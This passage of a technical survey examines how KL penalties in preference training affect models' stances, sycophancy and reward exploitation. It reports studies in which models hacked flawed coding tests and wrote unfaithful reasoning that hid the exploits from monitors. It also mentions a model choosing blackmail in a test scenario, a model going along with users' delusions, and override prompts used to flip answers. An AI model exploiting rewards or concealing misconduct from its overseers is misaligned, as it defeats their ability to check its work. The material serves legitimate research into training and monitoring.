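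Each model's starting point explains more. We can roughly infer it from the drifts, because no share can fall below zero. Across runs from the WildChat Llama model, the neutral share of its answers on abortion fell by up to 86 points, the supportive share by up to 5 and the opposing share by up to 3. The model must therefore have started with 86% to 92% of its answers neutral and at most 9% opposed. By the same reasoning, the Alpaca model started with 46% to 59% of its answers in support and 17% to 30% opposed.

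The preference data contained no neutral answers, so the reward model was not trained to score them. In the Alpaca model, PPO seems to have replaced supportive answers with opposing ones, as support fell by 34 points, opposition rose by 35 and the neutral share hardly changed. The WildChat model had few supportive answers to replace. If PPO had multiplied the ratio of opposing to supportive answers by the same factor in both models and left the neutral answers unchanged, opposition in the WildChat model would have risen by 3 to 8 points. It rose by 1, so the models' starting stances account for most of the difference between them on abortion.

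They do not account for it on climate action. The WildChat Llama model supported the topic in at least 40% of its answers, so many answers could have switched to opposition, and the same calculation predicts a rise in opposition of at least 11 points. The actual rise was 4 points, compared with 42 for the Alpaca model.

Something else must also have kept the WildChat model from changing. It had gone through about 6,000 SFT updates, compared with about 1,100 for the Alpaca model, and may have assigned such high probability to its usual wording that any departure led to a large KL penalty. The reward model may also have happened to score the WildChat model's neutral answers well. Comparing the log-probabilities that the two SFT models assign to the same opposing answers would test the first explanation.

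### Two sweeps of the coefficient

Bhatia and colleagues also varied PPO's KL coefficient for the WildChat Llama model on three topics. A large coefficient kept the model's stances close to those of the SFT model, and a smaller one let them drift further. This is better evidence of the penalty's effect than the comparison between algorithms, because the reference model stays the same. The test questions came from PRISM and the training prompts from elsewhere, so the sweep also covers questions not used in training, though on familiar topics.

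However, the share of supportive answers measures only how far the model moved from its demonstrations, which is the control side of the supposed trade-off. It does not show whether the stance that the reward favoured held up better under pressure when β was low.

A second sweep varied β in DPO. According to Bhatia and colleagues, smaller values of β keep the policy closer to the reference and larger values permit more drift, which is the reverse of the usual reading. In DPO as they define it, β acts as the KL coefficient, so a smaller β should permit more drift. The weight that DPO gives each pair starts at 0.5 and falls as the policy favours the preferred answer more than the reference does. At β = 0.1, the weight reaches 0.05 when the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities has risen by 29 nats. At β = 0.01, that takes 294 nats, so the loss keeps pushing the policy away from the reference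 for much longer.

Differences in notation don't explain the discrepancy, because Bhatia and colleagues write DPO in the standard way, although some papers, such as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the KL term by 1/β. The effect could be real in a short run, because DPO's gradient is also multiplied by β, which makes the early updates smaller when β is small. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this by rescaling the gradient. The sentence may also state the effect backwards. Until someone repeats the sweep, a developer who uses DPO should check the direction with two short runs instead of relying on either account.

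### Mixed opinions in the demonstrations

Demonstration writers don't always agree with each other. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled how much they disagreed. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with and without a college degree, gave different majority answers. They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 paraphrases, and held out the other half as new questions. They built 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

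Liu and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They set GRPO's KL coefficient to 0 because, they explain, the pretrained model would have been the wrong reference for a policy that had already gone through SFT or DPO. A frozen copy of the SFT model would have avoided this problem, and the DPO runs did use their starting checkpoint as the reference, with β = 0.1. The GRPO runs therefore show how a model's values change without a KL penalty.

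On the trained questions, the models exaggerated the majority in their data. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions when 60% of the political answers in its data were Democratic, and on 26% when 40% were. When 80% of the answers came from college graduates, it sided with graduates on 97% of the questions.

Some of this exaggeration comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 60:40 mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer 60% probability on every question, so it would score as 100% Democratic. When the researchers compared full probability distributions, the exaggeration shrank on every path, most of all after SFT alone, but did not disappear. It was much weaker when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

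The next table gives the average amplification, in percentage points, across the three models and three pairs of groups. The maximum possible score for any path is 25. The last column comes from a separate experiment on political questions, in which the researchers tried to bring 11 SFT models with different political leanings back to an even balance by varying the data in the final stage.

| Training path | Amplification on trained questions | On new questions | Starting models, out of 11, that no final mixture brought back to balance |
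|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice, for the last column) | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17 | −7 | at most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 9 | −8 | at most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | −10 | 4 to 8, depending on the model |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 13 | −9 | 0 to 7, depending on the model |

The negative figures mean that the models still leaned on new questions towards the majority in their data, but less than the data did. Training on opinions thus carries over, more weakly, to questions the demonstrations did not include.

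A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set of answers could undo any leaning, but DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it had started. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong leaning. This is what an anchor to the earlier checkpoint should do, and it fits the partial shifts that Bhatia and colleagues saw.

After SFT had made a Llama model entirely Republican, GRPO never made it even balanced, although there was no KL penalty to hold it back and some runs rewarded the Democratic answer every time. The likely reason is that the model almost never sampled a Democratic answer, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce.

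A model can keep its SFT values through reinforcement learning because it never samples responses that express different ones. Showing that the KL penalty preserved a stance requires ruling this out, for example by repeating the run at β = 0.

### How often answers flip under pressure

The most direct evidence on robustness comes from another experiment by Liu and colleagues, who tried to change the answers that 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave to political questions. They counted a flip when a model switched from the answer of the group it leaned towards to the other group's.

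Two of the methods only added text to the prompt. The endorsement prompts stated the opposing answer, sometimes as the view of most people or of researchers, and the override prompts instructed the model to disregard its instructions and choose that answer. Two other methods changed the model itself. One removed half of the parameter change from the last stage of training, and the other fine-tuned the model on 40 examples of opposing answers to other questions. A fifth method added a steering vector to the model's activations, and its results varied by base model.

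The table shows flip rates after two stages of training. The left column gives the model's leaning after SFT and then after the final stage.

| Leaning after SFT, then at the end | Endorsement | Override | Half of last change removed | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Republican | 0% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral, Republican | 2% | 10% | 11% | 36% |
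| Neutral, Democratic | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican, Democratic | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, Republican | 2% | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Models that took a clear side in SFT and kept it were the hardest to shift to another position. Here, models that imitated the demonstrations closely were also more robust, at least when the demonstrations all took the same side.

Models that had changed sides resisted prompts as well as those that hadn't, but further training reversed their opinions much more easily. The stability of the new opinions depended heavily on the method that had produced them. When DPO had turned a Republican model Democratic, removing half of DPO's effect flipped 94% of the answers back, compared with 38% when a second round of SFT had made the change. After three stages of training, 40 opposing examples flipped 83% of the answers in models that had gone from Republican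 to Democratic, but only 25% in those that had stayed Republican.

If a developer uses a reward to correct an opinion in the SFT model, the corrected model may look fine in conversation but lose the correction when a customer fine-tunes it on a few dozen examples. Correcting the demonstrations and repeating SFT is probably safer, though the experiment did not compare the two approaches directly.

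The neutral models had seen Democratic and Republican answers in equal numbers, and many had little confidence in either, so a small push was enough to tip them. But a model that has learned to set out both sides of the argument about the church has consistently been shown a third kind of answer, and this experiment gives no evidence that it would be as easy to sway.

A more basic problem is that, to a large extent, the models had learned which number to choose rather than a value. The training data always listed the options for a given question in the same order and numbered them. When the researchers reversed the order, the trend usually reversed too, so models with more Democratic training data agreed less often with Democrats. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the data. The flip rates still show how well a trained choice resists pressure, but they are weaker evidence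 of the opinions a model expresses in its own words.

They are also worse for new questions. Among models that were Republican throughout, 40 opposing examples flipped 20% of answers to trained questions and about 43% of answers to new ones. The experiment didn't vary DPO's β or GRPO's coefficient, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have made any of these models more or less robust.

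### Production models that change little after SFT

Findings from small models may not apply to large ones, so a result from Gemini is useful. In an informal 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

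The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores on moral dilemmas for an AI system, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a coding task in which the model could cheat, and 50,000 real user prompts. The team had not expected this, and they warn against generalizing the result to other model families.

The result fits the idea that SFT settles a model's values, but the update leaves open whether a KL penalty was the cause. The later rewards may have had little to do with safety, or they may have favoured the same behaviour as the SFT data. Like the Republican Llama, the production models may have rarely produced different behaviour during training. Each of these would produce the same scores without a KL penalty.

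Results from Olmo 3, an open model, give some support to the idea that the rewards had little to do with values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the 7-billion-parameter version after every stage. *where do llm values come from*, a longer account of the work, explains that they used about 44,000 requests, each setting two values from a list of 265 against each other, and ranked the values by how often each one won. The ranking changed a great deal during the SFT stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, and again during DPO. It barely changed during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect this is because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check.

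The model's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell again during DPO, and after DPO the model had learned to go along with a user's delusions. Sun and colleagues could predict much of the change from the DPO data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual shifts. DPO includes an anchor to the SFT model, so these results show that an anchor of ordinary strength doesn't guarantee that values survive when the preference data consistently favour something else.

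If SFT settles most of a model's values, values that nobody intended to teach will survive too. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team looked at two odd traits that Gemini 3 Flash showed after SFT. It often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it tended to choose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but they largely did not appear when the team used Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

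Deleting suspicious examples did not help much. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed them. The same was true for blackmail with the roughly 5% of prompts in which the model played a role. A developer who uses another model to write demonstrations should therefore check whether the SFT model has picked up that model's habits before using the SFT model as a reference, and should replace bad demonstrations instead of just deleting them.

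Liu and colleagues also found a related risk in distillation. They had politically slanted models answer mathematics and general knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up a slight version of the slant, between 1 and 6 points on average, even though the data contained no political questions.

### Moral and sycophancy rewards

None of this shows what effect β has when the reward concerns morality, honesty or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong). The nearest result comes from *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026). The researchers first fine-tuned a model on the answers it should give when nobody is pressing it, so that the SFT model was a good reference to stay close to. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward for sticking to the evidence under pressure.

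They set the KL coefficient β to 0.2, because at lower values the policy collapsed and did much worse on one of their measures of resistance to pressure. Here a higher β gave both more control and more robustness. This is weaker evidence than a full sweep, because it was given only as the reason for one setting, and a collapsed policy would probably do badly on any test. Still, it counts against the simple expectation that loosening the penalty makes good behaviour more robust.

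Other experiments varied the reward rather than the KL coefficient. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 GRPO runs, half with rewards that emphasised a particular value and half with rewards that suppressed one. The researchers scored sycophancy from 0 to 6, and a neutral run scored 2.61. Nineteen of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored higher than the neutral run, and all 20 that suppressed one scored lower. The confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 runs overlapped that of the neutral run, so the pattern is convincing only across the runs as a whole. It still suggests that rewarding one value can make a model more sycophantic in general, which a developer would miss by testing only that value.

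Research on moral rewards has mostly examined whether the training carries over to new cases. An early example, *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), trained five versions of a model, each with a reward for a different moral value, and tested them on 5,000 new questions. But the same classifiers supplied the rewards and scored the answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit a classifier would also have scored well.

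*MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for reasoning within a chosen moral framework and found that they applied the framework to scenarios outside the training set. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested a harder kind of transfer. It trained models with PPO on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, and then tried to undermine the result by assigning the models a persona. The β of 0.5 in its formula is the weight on the reward for moral reasoning, not on the KL penalty.

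Earlier research seldom looked at values. Bhatia and colleagues note that previous studies of preference training, including that of Kirk and colleagues (2023), concentrated on benchmark performance and efficiency. The results described here include no sweep that varied only the KL coefficient while holding a moral, honesty or sycophancy reward fixed, and then tested the models both on new questions and under pressure. For honesty, they do not include even a partial sweep.

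### Measuring stances in a training run

A developer can run such a test on the model that answers questions about the church with perhaps 200 questions of value, half on subjects that the demonstrations cover and half on new ones. The developer samples several free-text answers to each question from the SFT model and from the policy at each β, then sorts them as for, against, balanced, or refusal. Keeping refusals separate from balanced answers avoids the main weakness of the neutral label.

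Each question should appear in two opposite forms, such as whether the council should demolish the church and whether it should preserve it. A model that has learned to say yes will say yes to both, which a model with a real opinion would not do. The developer then repeats the questions, once with a user who states a view and once with a user who states the opposite view, and counts how often the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

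The comparison should include a run at β = 0. If the stances stay the same in that run, the penalty isn't preserving them, and the developer should check whether the policy ever samples a different stance. Fine-tuning each finished model on a few dozen opposing examples is also worthwhile, since the flip rates suggest this exposes weaknesses that no prompt reveals.

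## Reward exploitation that the penalty does not stop

The divergence from the SFT model is an average over everything the policy writes, so a small value doesn't rule out bad behaviour. A policy can gain a lot by exploiting the reward in a tiny share of its responses. It can also change the few tokens that matter and leave the rest unchanged. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a teacher model learned to say nothing while staying within its KL budget throughout.

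### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference model's responses have very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

e^(s·t) · P(error > t) → ∞ as t grows.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while a normal distribution has a light tail.

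The proof picks a threshold t and makes responses with errors above t more frequent, until they are a share c/t of the policy's output. All other responses keep their relative proportions. Each boosted response adds at least t to the score, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(error > t)).

With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. Since c can be any number, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no divergence.

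For example, if P(error > t) = 1/t³, errors above 100 points occur once in a million responses. The table shows four policies that make these errors more common.

| Threshold for the error | Frequency in the reference model | Frequency in the policy | Proxy reward gained | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10^6 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
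| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10^24 | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

If the boosted responses are of average quality, none of these policies gains any true reward. For comparison, if the proxy reward followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.0045 nats could raise the average proxy reward by at most 0.1 points.

Raising β doesn't help. Even at β = 1,000, the last policy gains 15,000 points of reward and loses only 4.5 to the penalty. The formula for the best policy requires the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model to be finite. Here that average is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

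The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. No training run will sample a response with a probability of one in 10^24. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. They worry more about developers who fix the divergence at a target, as an adaptive controller does. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy under a fixed limit gains more by giving up some quality and making its exploits more extreme than by exploiting less often.

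### When the penalty does work

The same paper also proves that lowering β towards zero raises the best policy's true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. Suppose both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error. The best policy then gains 1/β in true reward and 4/β in error, so the true reward improves at every β but accounts for only a fifth of the apparent improvement.

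Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one point of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. As the score threshold for selecting answers rises, the mean true reward of the selected answers eventually falls back to the overall average. At a threshold 5 points above average, roughly 19,000 mediocre answers pass because of error for every answer whose true reward is above the threshold.

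A reward model that prefers confident dates has such a fault. Its error may never exceed a point or two, so the tail of the error distribution is harmless, but the error is largest where the records conflict and confidence is least justified. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence between error and true reward also explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall.

### The tails of real reward models

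To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for the random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts each looked like a bell curve. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous.

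Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they describe scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it in 1% of responses would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by 0.026 points. With the same divergence, a policy could draw all its responses from the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's, so this exploit is a very inefficient way to raise reward.

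These results suggest that heavy tails were not the main problem for reward models of this type. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small and old. A light tail in the total score also doesn't show that the errors are independent of quality. If heavy tails are a concern, capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal, for example by making a trading agent ignore very large losses.

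### The chi-squared penalty

KL divergence is lenient towards rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1].

A response that becomes a thousand times as likely contributes 6.9 to the average for KL divergence and 999 to the average for χ². Of the four policies in the heavy-tail table, the last has the smallest KL divergence, but its χ² is 10^16, compared with about 10,000 for the first.

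Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the reference model's outputs. They speak of reward hacking when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference model's. Writing σ for a standard deviation under the reference model, they prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

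If the bracket is positive, the true reward has risen. The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty of λ · √χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²). Suppose that in the heavy-tail case the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent of the error. The proxy then has a standard deviation of 1, r is 0.5 and λ is 0.87. The penalty would subtract 87 points from the first policy in the table, which gains 15.

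The guarantee holds only while the policy stays close to the demonstration-trained model. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed rewards, the bracket turns negative once the proxy reward has risen by about 1.3 standard deviations. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.9 nats, which many useful runs far exceed.

A χ² penalty separates rare exploits from common improvements better than a KL penalty does. Suppose the SFT model gives a good explanation in 5% of its answers to one prompt, which earns an extra half point, and produces an exploit in 0.1% of its answers to another, which earns an extra full point. If each penalty is set so that the explanation rises to 50% of answers, the exploit rises to 27% under the KL penalty and 2% under a penalty of β · χ². However, the χ² penalty holds back good responses just as strongly when they are as rare as the exploit.

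In the chat model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The other experiments used three simulators. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Chat | Traffic control | Glucose control | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
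| Reference policy | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL between actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² between actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| χ² between states and actions | same as above | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |

For the chat model, the advantage of χ² over KL is 0.13 points, less than the 0.27 spread between the KL seeds. The more convincing benefits of χ² are that its runs varied less and that it worked over a wider range of coefficients. The wider range matters because Laidlaw and colleagues picked each best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

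The bottom row compares how often the two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once, this comparison is equivalent to comparing actions alone, because no later situations follow. The paper's more important lesson seems to be that the two comparisons differ for an agent that takes many steps.

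### Exploits that vanish from the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *Preliminary investigation* that the KL penalty made this text less honest in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

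The researchers trained models on coding problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time, in test environments with known flaws. They told the models about the flaws and asked them not to exploit these, but rewarded them for passing the tests. They compared runs with no KL penalty to runs with β = 0.02, where the penalty contributed roughly 2% to 3% of the total loss. A language model then judged whether each piece of reasoning matched the code that followed it. Reasoning was unfaithful if, for example, it described an earnest attempt at the problem but the code exploited the tests.

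The models learned to exploit the tests with or without the penalty. Across three random seeds, Olmo-3-32b openly described the exploits in its reasoning when trained without the penalty, but consistently produced unfaithful reasoning when trained with it. For Qwen-2.5-32b, which was run with only one seed, the share of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

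UK AISI's explanation is that the penalty suppresses written reasoning about the exploits. The model can carry them out without writing about them, so writing about them earns no extra reward. The penalty then pulls the reasoning back towards what the reference model would normally write, which is a sincere attempt at the problem. The main rival explanation is that the model memorised a few exploits that worked everywhere and no longer needed to think. That fits less well, because the Olmo models trained without a penalty had the same exploits available and still described them.

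The way the code applied the penalty may also have contributed. Suppose the reference model mentions an exploit in one response in 1,000 and then uses it 90% of the time, but uses it only once in 100,000 responses after ordinary reasoning. An open exploit, which the reasoning mentions, then incurs a total penalty of 7.0 nats, and a silent one incurs 11.5. By the equal-reward rule, open exploits should stay about 90 times as common as silent ones at any β. But UK AISI put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, where the penalty on each token depends only on that token's own probability ratio. The reasoning that mentions the exploit is penalized 6.9 nats, and ordinary reasoning is not penalized. The 11.5 nats for the silent exploit's code don't count against the ordinary reasoning that made that code unlikely. Repeating the runs with the penalty in the reward would test this explanation.

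UK AISI tried two remedies for unfaithful reasoning, neither of which is meant to stop the exploitation itself. Applying the KL penalty only to the final code, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. In a setup where passing the tests earned 4 points, subtracting 0.5 whenever the judge found a mismatch made the reasoning almost completely faithful. This second remedy also trains the model against the judge that is supposed to catch unfaithful reasoning, and the researchers are unsure whether the model would eventually learn to satisfy the judge without being honest.

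The models that reasoned openly about their exploits also showed misalignment about three times as often on separate tests. This held both for the models trained without a penalty and for those rewarded for faithfulness. UK AISI suggests that a model that spells out its misconduct may absorb it more deeply, while one that exploits silently may have learned only a narrow habit. If so, making exploitation easier to see may also worsen its side effects, which is a good reason to fix the reward instead of relying on the monitor.

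*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also varies the penalty by token. It makes the penalty strictest on the tokens that matter most to the reward, arguing that exploitation has the most to gain there. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the penalty and restrict the reward's influence. They train models on mathematics without answer keys by rewarding answers that agree with the model's other attempts, and they block the reward's gradient on the tokens of the final answer. Without this block, models can learn to give the same answer to everything. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3 across nine benchmarks with the block, 41.4 with ordinary majority voting and 43.9 with correct answers as the reward.

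### Whether this happens in production

Golechha and his colleagues say they are unsure how much their result matters, partly because they don't know whether the leading companies use a KL penalty. They name DeepSeek and Kimi among several open recipes that include one or an equivalent, but Lambert finds none in the recipe for Kimi K3. Their set-up also had only three exploits, which were easy and worked on every problem. Companies may filter such exploits out of their training environments, and their models may be more faithful to begin with.

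Other evidence suggests that these results are relevant to real training. The exploits came from flaws that had existed in Anthropic's real training environments. UK AISI also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always identify known exploits in several test sets without any written reasoning. A model that can do this could stop mentioning an exploit in its reasoning and still use it.

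The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). That would reduce the problem at its source, provided the tests measured what the models did and not only what they wrote about it.

Google saw a similar effect, with a more direct cause, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of the solutions that indicate exploitation rose by 26% over the run, while words about exploitation in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of exploits that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of exploits also rose by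 26%, unmentioned exploits became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that penalizing the text made the mentions disappear, although Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

Google's penalty targeted mentions of shortcuts, while UK AISI's was general and unrelated to exploitation, so a developer could avoid Google's mistake and still make UK AISI's. UK AISI's researchers conclude that a company that says it doesn't train on its models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty applied to that reasoning.

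### Reading the logs of a run

Developers usually log the divergence as a single average over tokens. They should at least log it separately for reasoning and final output. In UK AISI's runs, the divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful than when it was faithful. Output that moves away from the SFT model while the reasoning stays close to it is therefore a warning sign, although it can also mean that the model has learned a new answer format.

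Average KL per token can hide a large change at a single decisive token. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a response into stretches of 100 to 500 ordinary tokens and the single tokens at which the model decides whether to stop or try again. The penalty on the stretches is about 100 times the penalty on the decisions. In the church example, suppose one token commits the model to a confident answer, and training raises that token's probability from 20% to 99%. This adds 1.5 nats at the token, but only 0.005 nats per token to the average over a 300-token answer. Recording the largest divergences in each batch, with the tokens where they occur, would show the change immediately.

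The highest-scoring outputs are worth reading at every checkpoint. If an exploit appears in 0.01% of responses, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of containing it. About ten of 100,000 logged responses should contain it, and if their scores are extreme, sorting by score will put them at the top. UK AISI's researchers hadn't expected unfaithful reasoning and discovered it by reading responses by hand. Reviewers should read the reasoning and the output together, since neither looks strange alone.

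Heavy tails also show up in the reward figures, where the mean rises while the median hardly moves and the divergence stays small. For rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean can't rise by more than σ · √(2 · KL). At 2 nats the limit is 2σ, so a policy that has gained 5σ has found responses that the bell curve doesn't describe, and someone should read them. When a policy instead collapses onto one answer, the number of distinct answers falls. Ye and colleagues found that this number dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until whole batches shared a single answer.

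None of these figures shows whether a reward model is moderately wrong on nearly every prompt. To detect that, the developer needs a second reward that isn't used in training. The developer can follow Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a larger reward model to evaluate a smaller one. The developer measures the correlation between the two rewards on the SFT model's responses and again on the policy's. If the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.1, for example, the policy has moved to responses where at least one of the two rewards is unreliable.

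The second reward has to be independent in its data as well as its parameters. Two models trained on the same users' choices will both score "1342" higher, and their scores will still agree as the hedges disappear. The expert comparisons used to choose β make a better second reward, even if there are only a few hundred of them. The second reward must also stay out of the training objective. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't report a run trained on their larger reward model because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit it too.
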